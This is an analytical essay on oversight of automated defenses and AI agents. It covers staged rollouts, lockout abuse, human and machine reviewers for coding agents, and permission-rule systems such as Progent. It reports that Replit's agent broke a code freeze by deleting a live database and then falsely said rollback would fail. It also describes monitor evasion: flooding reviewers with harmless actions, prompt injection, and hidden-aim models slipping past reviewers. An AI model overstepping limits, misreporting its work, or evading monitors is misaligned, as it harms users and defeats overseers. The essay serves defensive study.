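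The December outage began with a protective change that Cloudflare released gradually. Researchers had disclosed a serious flaw in React, software that many websites use, and Cloudflare wanted its firewall to inspect a larger part of each request. During the rollout, staff noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off. They used a killswitch, which disables a misbehaving rule on every server within seconds.

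The killswitch was built for fast reversal, but nobody had used it on this kind of rule before. Using it caused the outage by exposing an error that had been in Cloudflare's older code for years, and the affected servers began returning error pages.

Cloudflare's two reports differ slightly on why this change went out so fast. On the day of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) wrote that nobody needed the testing tool at that time and that it had no effect on customer traffic, which suggests there was no hurry. Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) linked the change to the need to get ahead of attackers. The first account explains the speed better, because the urgent part was the React protection, which was going out gradually. Turning off the tool took seconds because the killswitch had no slower setting. Cloudflare also conceded in the later report that near-instant changes across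 the network are "rarely necessary".

By spring 2026, Cloudflare had extended staged rollouts to most of its configuration changes, with automatic reversal if something goes wrong. A server that cannot read a new configuration now keeps the last one that worked, where possible. If there is none, it lets traffic through or blocks it, whichever would do less harm for that product. Letting traffic through keeps websites available but gives attackers a reason to try to break the filter. Cloudflare also created backup ways for staff to reach 18 key services, and more than 200 people practiced using them in April.

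Cloudflare says these changes would have prevented both outages in 2025. That is plausible, but in 2019 it also believed that "such an outage will never recur". It may have been right about that kind of rule, but it had left the same risk in place elsewhere.

### When to skip a staged rollout

A staged rollout delays protection for every machine that isn't in the first group. Releasing an update to everyone at once is worthwhile only if

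$$A \times W > f \times H$$

where A is the damage per hour that the update would prevent on machines still waiting for it, W is the delay in hours, f is the chance that the update has a serious fault that staging would catch, and H is the extra harm if that fault reaches everyone.

CrowdStrike released about 11 updates a day, or 4,000 a year. Suppose that one in 10,000 has a fault that causes a worldwide crash, or one every two and a half years, and that each crash costs $5 billion. The expected loss is then $500,000 per update. A four-hour rollout would be worthwhile unless the update would prevent more than $125,000 of damage an hour. An update that only gathers data prevents almost no damage.

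A rule to stop a worm like Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, would be useless if it arrived four hours late. Defenders therefore also need a fast route for updates, but they should choose the route for each update based on its urgency. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare instead gave the fast route to whole categories of changes, most of which were probably not urgent.

Even a fast route can usually include a short test. With the same assumed costs, trying an update on a few machines for ten minutes is worthwhile unless the delay would allow more than $3 million an hour in preventable damage. A ten-minute test would probably have exposed both CrowdStrike's fault and Cloudflare's 2019 fault.

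The first group also has to resemble the rest. Cloudflare's December fault affected only sites that used both an older version of its software and a particular set of rules, so a trial on the newer version would have missed it. If 28% of sites had the affected combination, a random group of ten would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If only one site in a thousand had it, the group would need about 3,000 sites for a similar chance, as in the audit example. A short trial also misses faults that take days to appear.

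### Attackers who set off the defense

Many systems lock an account after too many wrong passwords, to stop people from guessing. The lock also keeps out the account's owner, so a stranger who knows an employee's username may be able to keep that employee from working by entering wrong passwords. MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalog of attack methods, rates the likelihood of such attacks as high.

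In *Account Lockouts*, Liu, Squires and colleagues measured how many organizations were exposed by looking for publicly reachable login pages connected to Microsoft's account system at the Fortune 1000 companies and 1,066 universities. They found them at 76.5% of the companies and 57.8% of the universities, or two thirds of all 2,066 organizations. One account often opens email, video calls and many other services, so a single lockout can keep someone out of all of them.

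The researchers tested the attack at only one company, a multinational that had agreed to it and created an account for the test. They did not lock anyone out at the surveyed organizations, so the percentages count organizations where outsiders could reach a suitable login page. Some of these may have had protections that the survey did not detect.

The trigger is at fault here, because outsiders can lock an account by entering wrong passwords. Allowing more wrong passwords would spare forgetful employees but would hardly hinder an attacker. Requiring a second proof of identity doesn't help either, because the system counts the wrong password before it asks for anything else. Making the lock expire automatically limits the harm from an accidental lockout, but it helps much less against an attacker who can trigger the lock again as soon as it ends.

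Liu and colleagues recommend counting failures separately according to where a login attempt comes from and what else the person can provide. Wrong passwords from strangers would then not lock out an employee who logs in from the office, through a recognized home router, or with a private code. They built versions of the router and code options and found that both worked with little added delay. MITRE also suggests considering the source of an attempt, along with locks that grow longer with each wrong password until the account locks completely. Those locks would slow someone guessing passwords but help someone trying to lock the owner out.

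More capable defenses can have the same weakness. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organization, found that attackers can make automatic defenses disable accounts on a large scale. In the test, Microsoft's attack disruption disabled all 18 accounts on a small network, including the administrator's, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Microsoft did not comment on the paper. It advised customers to keep the feature on and make selective exceptions, because even minutes of delay can be harmful in a real attack.

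Microsoft's 99% precision figure is of little use for judging this risk. If an intruder on the network gets the software to disable accounts, the detection is correct and would presumably count as a success. As with blocking web traffic to stop a worm, a defender also has to count the harm the response does during a real attack, and here the attacker wants that harm.

One remedy is to limit how many accounts software may disable before a person has to approve more. In the test, a limit of five would have left 13 accounts working. But an attacker could use up the limit on unimportant accounts, and the defense would then have to wait for approval before containing the real intrusion. Separate limits for different groups of accounts would make this harder.

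Another precaution is to exempt an administrator account, so that someone can always undo what the software has done. An intruder could take over the exempt account, but this risk is smaller if staff use the account only in emergencies and the system alerts several people to every login, because any unexpected login would then be suspicious.

A milder automatic response reduces what an attacker can gain by triggering it. If someone triggered a defense that locked out 5,000 employees for half an hour, the lost time would cost $125,000 at $50 an hour. If the defense instead required an extra one-minute login check from each employee, the lost time would cost about $4,200.

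## Should people or another model approve each action of an AI agent?

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare could have released most of their updates more slowly, because no attacker was forcing them to hurry. Most AI agents are in the same position. Waiting for approval usually only delays a coding agent's work, although a defender who waits during a cyberattack may lose a database.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes the productivity lost at OpenAI when agents have to stop every few minutes for permission. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three finished code changes. If the agent had stopped for approval at 10:20 while the engineer slept, it would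 have sat idle for most of the night but done no harm.

Outside events set the pace for some agents. Online advertising auctions close in milliseconds, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out, so an agent that bids in them can't wait for a person. Competition also creates pressure, since a company whose agents wait may ship its product later than a rival. But unlike a defender, who can't make a 40-second theft last four minutes longer, the company can choose to accept the delay.

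### Slowing agents to the reviewer's pace

The simplest way to use this freedom is to pause agents when too many requests are waiting. In the earlier example, twenty agents that sent one action in fifty for review produced 144 requests an hour, and one person could handle 120. Suppose the company pauses ten of the agents whenever 20 requests are waiting. The other ten send 72 an hour, so the reviewer clears the queue in 25 minutes and all twenty resume. The queue then takes 50 minutes to reach 20 requests again. Over each cycle, the agents do 83% of the work they would do without pauses, and hardly any request waits longer than ten minutes.

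A short queue can be misleading, though, because reviewers may be keeping it short by passing more work unchecked. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at each piece of AI work and passes it unchecked if the risk looks low enough. The longer the queue, the more risk the reviewer accepts, because every minute spent on one item delays all the others, not because of fatigue or carelessness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends also tracking how long reviewers spend on each request.

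An attacker could exploit a reviewer's limits by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with the same tiring reviewer as before. When the software sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack never worked with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. These figures depend on an assumed rate of tiring, which nobody has yet measured for this kind of work.

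Pausing a whole agent is often unnecessary, because one doubtful step may affect only a few others. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a scheduler that records which steps depend on which. A step with serious enough side effects waits for a person, and the steps that need its result wait too. If nobody answers in time, the scheduler cancels the step. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, the system saves the complete request and lets the agent work on other tasks until the answer arrives. Before one agent waits for another's reply, *AutoSwarm* (2026) checks that the other agent can reply without needing the waiting agent's result, since otherwise both could wait forever.

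Suppose an agent has ten steps of one minute each. The third deletes an old customer table, and only the fourth and fifth depend on the deletion. If a person takes five minutes to approve it, an agent that stops completely needs 15 minutes. An agent that does the last five steps while it waits still finishes in ten. If the person takes 20 minutes, the totals are 30 and 25 minutes, because the agent has only five minutes of unrelated work to do during the wait.

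This works only if the list of dependencies is right. If the eighth step also reads the customer table and nobody recorded that, the agent may use data that is about to disappear. The agent may also change other files while a request is waiting, so a command that was safe when proposed may do something else 20 minutes later. The software should check for such changes before running the command.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

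Waiting for a person's approval is worthwhile only if the person can recognize a dangerous action. Anthropic published a test of whether people can in August 2026, when it announced that *auto mode* would become the default in Claude Code on several plans. Auto mode uses a *machine reviewer*, a second model or program that allows or blocks an agent's action before it runs. Anthropic was therefore justifying a new default in its own product. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

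Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the machine reviewer stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic's counts break down as follows.

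| | Person blocked it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Machine reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 |

In this test, mentioned earlier, people's rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the machine reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were hastier to begin with, repetition explains only part of the decline.

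Developers may protect their own work better than the 13.6% suggests, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also did not report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is so wide that these limitations are unlikely to reverse the result for clearly dangerous commands.

Anthropic's data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and auto mode may have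 changed which sessions were flagged.

Many users had already stopped approving individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 almost half of command-line users had standing rules that allowed practically any command. For these users, auto mode added a check where there had been almost none.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they were evidently reading them. They may have rejected many because they wanted something different built, rather than because they saw a danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products ask people to approve the plan instead of each step. This uses people's attention when they can contribute the most, but approving a plan does not determine which commands the agent will run to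 carry it out.

### Why reviewers stop checking

*Habituation* is a weakening response to something repeated, such as a prompt that has been harmless 50 times. *Over-trust* is the belief that a system must be right this time because it usually is. Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that over-trust affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions did little to remove it. People became less vigilant when the automation was consistently reliable and recovered their vigilance when its reliability varied.

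Ghanem also cites Bainbridge, who described a related problem four decades ago. As a system becomes more reliable, people have to take over less often, so they have had less practice when they face the remaining cases, which are harder. For example, a developer who has let an agent handle every database change for a year may have to judge one unaided when the agent does something strange.

Reviewers who approve prompts without reading them seldom see a reason to stop. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who approves everything unread is right 99.9% of the time and may go weeks without seeing any sign of trouble.

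The habit also appears in real work. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so it is unlikely that the reviewers had simply become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' changes had not become smaller either. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a steady trend in reviewers' approvals, with no sudden break, but it found no decline in the language of their comments, so a manager who read only the comments might not notice the change.

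Approval prompts can also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to the problems in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, people had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had given them too little detail. For example, a prompt may request permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Even an attentive person can't judge that command without opening the file.

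Ghanem recommends asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the machine's, because an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that this reduces over-reliance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving some decisions for people so that they keep their skills. Both measures take time, so they are practical only if people receive few requests.

### How a machine reviewer decides

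Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the machine reviewer reduces that number. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect them later through version control, which records changes. Most other actions, including web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), go to the reviewer.

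The reviewer is a language model with written criteria. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. It reasons through the case and decides again only if it flags the action.

Anthropic measured both steps on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. Adding the second step reduced mistaken blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At these rates, for every 10,000 harmless and ten dangerous actions, the second step would prevent 810 mistaken blocks and let about one more dangerous action through.

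Whether that is a good trade depends on what the extra action does and how much a mistaken block disrupts the work. Anthropic limited the disruption by telling the agent why it was blocked, and the agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The 17% is uncertain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

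The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages because they may contain prompt injections. This leaves the reviewer without some of the facts. For example, if an agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked that name up or made it up.

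In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which OpenAI describes as changing the reviewer without giving the agent more permissions. It reviews only actions that need to leave the agent's sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical set of 10,000 actions, in which the agent took 9,280 inside the sandbox and requested approval for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to proceed after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three, so a person would have received three requests instead of 720.

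Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it, and that it does not protect against a model that hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

A low rate of successful prompt injections can also be due to the agent rather than its reviewer. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three Anthropic models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the machine reviewer had very few attacks to stop that would otherwise have succeeded.

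### When the instructions are ambiguous

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test, missing 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. For example, a user might ask it to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project) without saying which ones.

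Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives totals of 115 missed actions and 27 stopped ones. Combined with the rates that Ji and colleagues report, these totals imply that the reviewer examined and allowed 64 of the 115. The other 51 were edits to project files, which never reached the reviewer. When the usual command for a task was missing, the agent often edited a file to get the same result, and a rule that had seemed safe for ordinary coding let these edits through.

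Even among the actions it examined, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones, so it stopped unauthorized actions slightly less often than authorized ones.

The figures of 11%, 17% and 81% differ mainly because the tests differed in difficulty. The 11% comes from commands that Anthropic chose to be clearly dangerous. The 17% comes from real cases that Anthropic's staff had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so a person had already recognized the problem. The 81% comes from Ji and colleagues, who built tasks around the boundary between what the user had and had not authorized, and who also counted file edits. They attribute the higher figure to the different workload and don't consider it a contradiction.

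Anthropic's 17% is probably closer to ordinary use, and the 81% is a better guide to what happens when someone gives a vague instruction on a shared system. Ji and colleagues ran their test by April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, including whether a project is public. The test did not include human reviewers, so it can't show whether people would have done better. When an instruction is ambiguous, the best response is often to ask the user which branches they meant, since only the user can answer that.

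### Judging a command by its effects

Like a person looking at "python3 setup.py", a machine reviewer that reads only the command has difficulty telling what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate, but in another it deletes the source code because of the project's own instructions.

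Wu and colleagues built a reviewer called Caper that runs each command in an isolated copy of the working environment before deciding whether to approve it. A program records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If it approves, the system keeps the result. If it refuses, the system restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

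Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly destroyed a file, and on 102 matching harmless tasks with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced auto mode in Claude Code, 6.9% did. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. They used an OpenAI model as the reviewer in both systems, so the results are better evidence about the two designs than about Anthropic's product. They also built both Caper and the hidden-damage tasks.

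Access to the record reduced the share of harmless twins that the same reviewing model blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%. Without the record, it blocked so many because they looked suspicious and it had no way to check them.

A reviewer like this works only if the agent can wait for its decision. Caper took 3.2 seconds to decide on a typical command. An agent that runs one command every ten seconds would slow down by about a quarter, which is acceptable for most coding work.

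Restoring a saved state cannot take back a sent email or a leaked password, so Wu and colleagues switched off the network during the trial. A malicious program could still detect the trial and wait until it ends to do harm, and the researchers did not test such attacks.

### Mistakes that the agent and its reviewer share

A second model is most useful when it catches mistakes that the first is likely to make. If the two models learned from similar material, they may have the same blind spots. Ghanem expresses this as

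$$\text{escape rate} = \text{mean error rate} \times \text{mean miss rate} + \text{covariance}$$

The escape rate is the share of actions that are both wrong and approved. The covariance measures whether the agent tends to make mistakes in the situations where the reviewer tends to miss them. It is zero if there is no such tendency.

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong and the reviewer misses 11% of wrong actions on average, as in Anthropic's test. If the agent's mistakes and the reviewer's misses are independent, 0.02 × 0.11 = 0.22% of all actions are mistakes that get through. If the reviewer is three times as likely as average to miss this agent's mistakes, the figure is 0.66%, and the difference, 0.44%, is the covariance. For twenty agents that together take 172,800 actions a day, there would be about 380 undetected mistakes a day in the first case and 1,140 in the second.

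The threefold figure can arise easily. Suppose a fifth of situations are hard, and the agent makes mistakes only in those, 10% of the time. The reviewer misses 33% of mistakes in hard situations and would miss 5.5% in easy ones, so its average miss rate across all situations is 11%. But because this agent never makes mistakes in easy situations, the reviewer misses 33% of the mistakes it actually makes, three times the average.

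A test with planted commands can't detect this, because the agent did not choose them. Anthropic's published figures allow a crude estimate of Ghanem's ratio, which divides the miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by the miss rate on planted ones. The reviewer missed 17% of real overreaching actions and 11% of planted commands, so the ratio is about 1.5. This is weak evidence of shared blind spots, because the planted commands were more obvious, the tests took place at different times, and there were only 52 real cases.

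Better evidence comes from comparisons between models. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how often two models make the same mistakes, after allowing for agreement by chance. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favored models similar to themselves. They concluded that this undermines the use of models to oversee other models.

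More capable models can still make the combination of agent and reviewer safer. Suppose the agent's error rate falls to 1% and the reviewer's miss rate to 5.5%. A company that multiplied the two rates and ignored the correlation would expect 0.055% of actions to be errors that the reviewer misses. If the correlation makes the true figure six times that, rather than three times as before, it is 0.33%, which is half the earlier 0.66%.

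Using another company's model as the reviewer should help, but perhaps less than expected, because AI companies train on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites Nogueira and colleagues, who combined programs from five models by majority vote and got less than half the improvement in reliability they would have gotten if the programs had failed independently. Anthropic and OpenAI each described a reviewer built on one of their own models. Hiding the agent's explanations from such a reviewer keeps the agent from persuading it, but does not remove assumptions that both models learned in training.

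People's mistakes can overlap with a model's too. In Anthropic's test, people stopped 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only six of the 116 (5%) that the reviewing model allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have stopped about 16. Requiring a person's approval as well as the model's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

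### When a person's approval is still worth the time

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and causes $10,000 of damage on average, and a person's 30-second review costs $0.50. If there is no other check, a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions prevents $1.36 of damage per action, which is worth the cost. The machine reviewer prevents $8.90 per action. If a person then checks everything the machine has allowed, they prevent only another $0.06 per action, which is less than the review costs.

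The second check is worthwhile when the average damage exceeds about $88,000, as it might when the agent is changing a system that customers depend on. It is also worthwhile if the person does much better than the testers did, which is more likely when the person has fewer requests to review and more time for each.

Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when an agent is working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

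A company could route such actions to a person whatever the machine reviewer decides. Otherwise, the person would see only the requests the machine refused and never the ones it wrongly approved. At the rate in OpenAI's example, three in 10,000 actions, the twenty agents would send about 52 refused requests a day. If one action in 1,000 also changes a live system, that adds 173. At five minutes each, all these reviews would take almost 19 hours a day. Two people working eight hours each could keep up if the company ran its agents at about 85% of full pace.

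## Can an envelope be written for an agent with open-ended tasks?

A rule written in advance takes none of a reviewer's time when an action comes up, so companies would gain a lot if rules could settle most of what their agents do. An envelope such as Microsoft's works for cyber defense because it covers a few well-understood kinds of action. It is harder to say in advance what an agent may do when its job is to fix a website or deal with an inbox.

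### How the two settings differ

| | Automatic cyber defense | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Available actions | A short list, such as isolating a device or disabling an account | Any command the computer accepts and any service the agent can reach |
| Who bears the effects | Mostly the network's owner | Also customers, suppliers and strangers |
| Correcting a mistake | Staff reconnect the device or account | Easy for most file changes, but often impossible for emails, payments and deletions |
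| What starts an action | A defined event, such as alarms from two detectors | An instruction in everyday language |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Each agent uses only a few of them, but a single tool can be open-ended. A tool that runs typed commands can delete a file, install a program or send data abroad, so permission to use it does very little to limit what the agent can do.

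The act-or-wait rule depends on whoever sets the envelope counting all the harm a mistake would cause. A company that wrongly isolates its own laptop bears most of the harm itself. If its agent emails a customer's medical details to a stranger, much of the harm falls on the customer, who had no say in the envelope. A company that counts only its own losses will set the limits too loosely.

Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. At that rate, the twenty agents in the earlier example would take about 1,400 irreversible actions a day.

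Instructions are also vaguer than alarms. Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* that "notify the customer" can mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or requesting approval. Software can test whether two detectors have raised an alarm, but someone or something has to interpret an instruction before testing whether an action fits it. The interpreter is usually the same model that chose the action.

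### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, whose users create software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent any changes to live systems. SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. The project's instruction file also prohibited further changes without explicit permission, according to *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026). At 4:26 a.m. the agent still ran "npm run db:push", a routine command for updating a database's structure, and deleted every table. The database held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

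The freeze existed only as text given to the model, and no software between the model and the database checked whether it was in force. The agent had full access to the database, and SaaStr had not realized that the app used it for both testing and live data. SaaStr writes that enforcing a true freeze was impossible on Replit at the time.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. According to a post by Lemkin that LatestLY reproduced, the rollback did work and restored the data. According to Replit's own documentation, quoted by The Stack, rollbacks covered database changes, but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks. Users should therefore check independently whether an action is reversible before believing an agent's answer. The agent's explanation for the deletion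 was that it had panicked at empty query results, but a model generates such text after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

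The separation addresses the cause more directly. Replit now states that the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Changes to the database's structure reach the live version when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. The command that deleted Lemkin's data would now affect only the test database, regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

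Two weaknesses remain. If the agent renames a column and the user approves publication without confirming that the change is a rename, the data in the column is lost. The published app also writes to the live database, and the agent may have written the app. Restrictions on the agent's direct actions do not cover the app's code, so if that code contains a faulty routine for clearing out old accounts, the routine will run with full permission.

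### Permission rules outside the model

To send an email or change a database, a model produces a request that names a tool and supplies the details, such as the email's recipient and text, and ordinary software carries it out. That software can first check the request against a list of rules. Because it does not interpret language, nobody can persuade it to make an exception. It runs the request only if the rules allow it. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent can try something else.

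Surapani and colleagues would decide whether to allow an action when the agent requests it, because every outside effect has to pass through a request. That is true only if the agent has no other way to act. An agent that can run shell commands and read a file containing the database password can connect to the database directly and avoid the check. The checking software should therefore hold the password, where the agent can't read it.

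*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One example applies whenever an agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, take a predefined action instead, or have a model reconsider the step.

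In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents. It also prevented every hazardous action in ten categories of simulated household robot tasks and every traffic violation in the self-driving scenarios that Wang and colleagues tried. The checks took milliseconds, so they would hardly slow an agent down.

AgentSpec allows an action unless a rule covers it, which suits open-ended work but depends on somebody having foreseen the danger. One of its example conditions checks for destructive commands such as "rm", which deletes files. A rule that checked only for such commands would have missed "npm run db:push".

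*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and blocks everything that no rule allows. Since nobody could write a list of rules for every task, a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the work proceeds. Before a change takes effect, a program that solves logic problems checks whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones blocked. If they would, a person has to approve the change; otherwise it applies automatically.

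In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The tasks turn out to be summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's account on the messaging service Slack. The model proposes permission to read the messages, look up the account and post to Slack, and the approver agrees. Once the agent has found the account name, the model limits the posting permission to that account, a change that requires no approval.

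One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so the software blocks the request. Even if the planted text also misleads the model that drafts the rules, that model can only propose permission to send email, and the approver can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. It reduced the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on one and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the other. The researchers report that the agents remained about as useful for legitimate tasks.

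A 1% success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who planted 100 messages would have a 63% chance that at least one worked. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and an attacker who found a message that worked could send it to many companies.

Only 6% of the rule changes in one collection needed approval. If each action by the twenty agents led to one proposed change, and each approval took 30 seconds, the approvals would occupy 3.6 people, compared with 60 for approving every action. Users can also judge a rule change more easily than a command. A person who asked for a summary can see that the agent has no reason to email a stranger, but may find it hard to predict the effects of a typed command.

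How well the system works depends on who or what approves new permissions. If the software automatically refused every request, the agent in the example could never have gotten past its first search, whereas if it granted every request, the planted instruction could have succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, discussed below, also warns that when the rules change during a task, planted text may loosen them. Requiring approval for new permissions guards against this only if the approver reads the requests.

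### When a permitted action is still wrong

The planted instruction is an example of prompt injection. A language model receives both the user's request and the material it reads as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a way around authorization. The attacker has no permission to read the inbox, but the agent does, so the attacker gets the agent to read it on the attacker's behalf.

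Permission rules stop this when the attacker needs an action that the task does not, but they help much less when the attacker can misuse an action that the task requires. In the Slack example, the final rules allow the agent to post any text to the user's account. A planted message could lead it to write in the summary that a supplier has changed its bank details. The rules would allow the post because the tool and the recipient are both correct, and the user might then pay the wrong account.

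According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a main limitation of Progent is that it checks tool requests but does nothing about attacks that work through the agent's written output. Stricter rules would not solve this problem, because nobody can list in advance every sentence that a truthful summary might contain. The paper also notes that Progent's protection depends on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them.

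A permitted action can also be wrong when no attacker is involved. An AI travel agent might book a cheaper flight that its rules allow, but rely on an outdated copy of the company's travel policy. Armesto and Kolb use cases like this to argue that an action needs more than the right tool and a valid account. They say the agent must also have understood the task, relied on acceptable evidence, followed the required procedure and had the authority to act.

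### A refund agent with a spending limit

Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that meet all four conditions a *delegation envelope*. In the simplest version, each condition either holds or does not. In practice an agent often has to estimate whether it has understood a request or whether the evidence is good enough, so they also define a version based on probability. The agent may take an action without asking if

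$$\Pr(\text{all four conditions hold}) \ge \alpha(R)$$

R measures how serious the action is, and α is the required confidence, which never falls as R rises. For example, deleting a database might require far more confidence than correcting a typo.

Armesto and Kolb present this as a concept for others to test, without measurements, and they don't specify α. For an online shop's refund agent, the act-or-wait rule can supply it. Suppose that asking a person costs $5 in staff time and delay, that the person always decides correctly, and that a wrong refund loses the whole amount. If p is the probability that the refund is right, paying without asking is cheaper when

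$$(1-p) \times \text{refund} < 5, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > 1 - \frac{5}{\text{refund}}$$

The agent would need to be 75% sure before paying $20, 95% sure before paying $100 and 97.5% sure before paying $200. These requirements are stricter than they look, because all four conditions have to hold. If the agent is 98% sure of each condition and the conditions are independent, it is only 92% sure of all four, so it could pay $50 without asking, but not $100.

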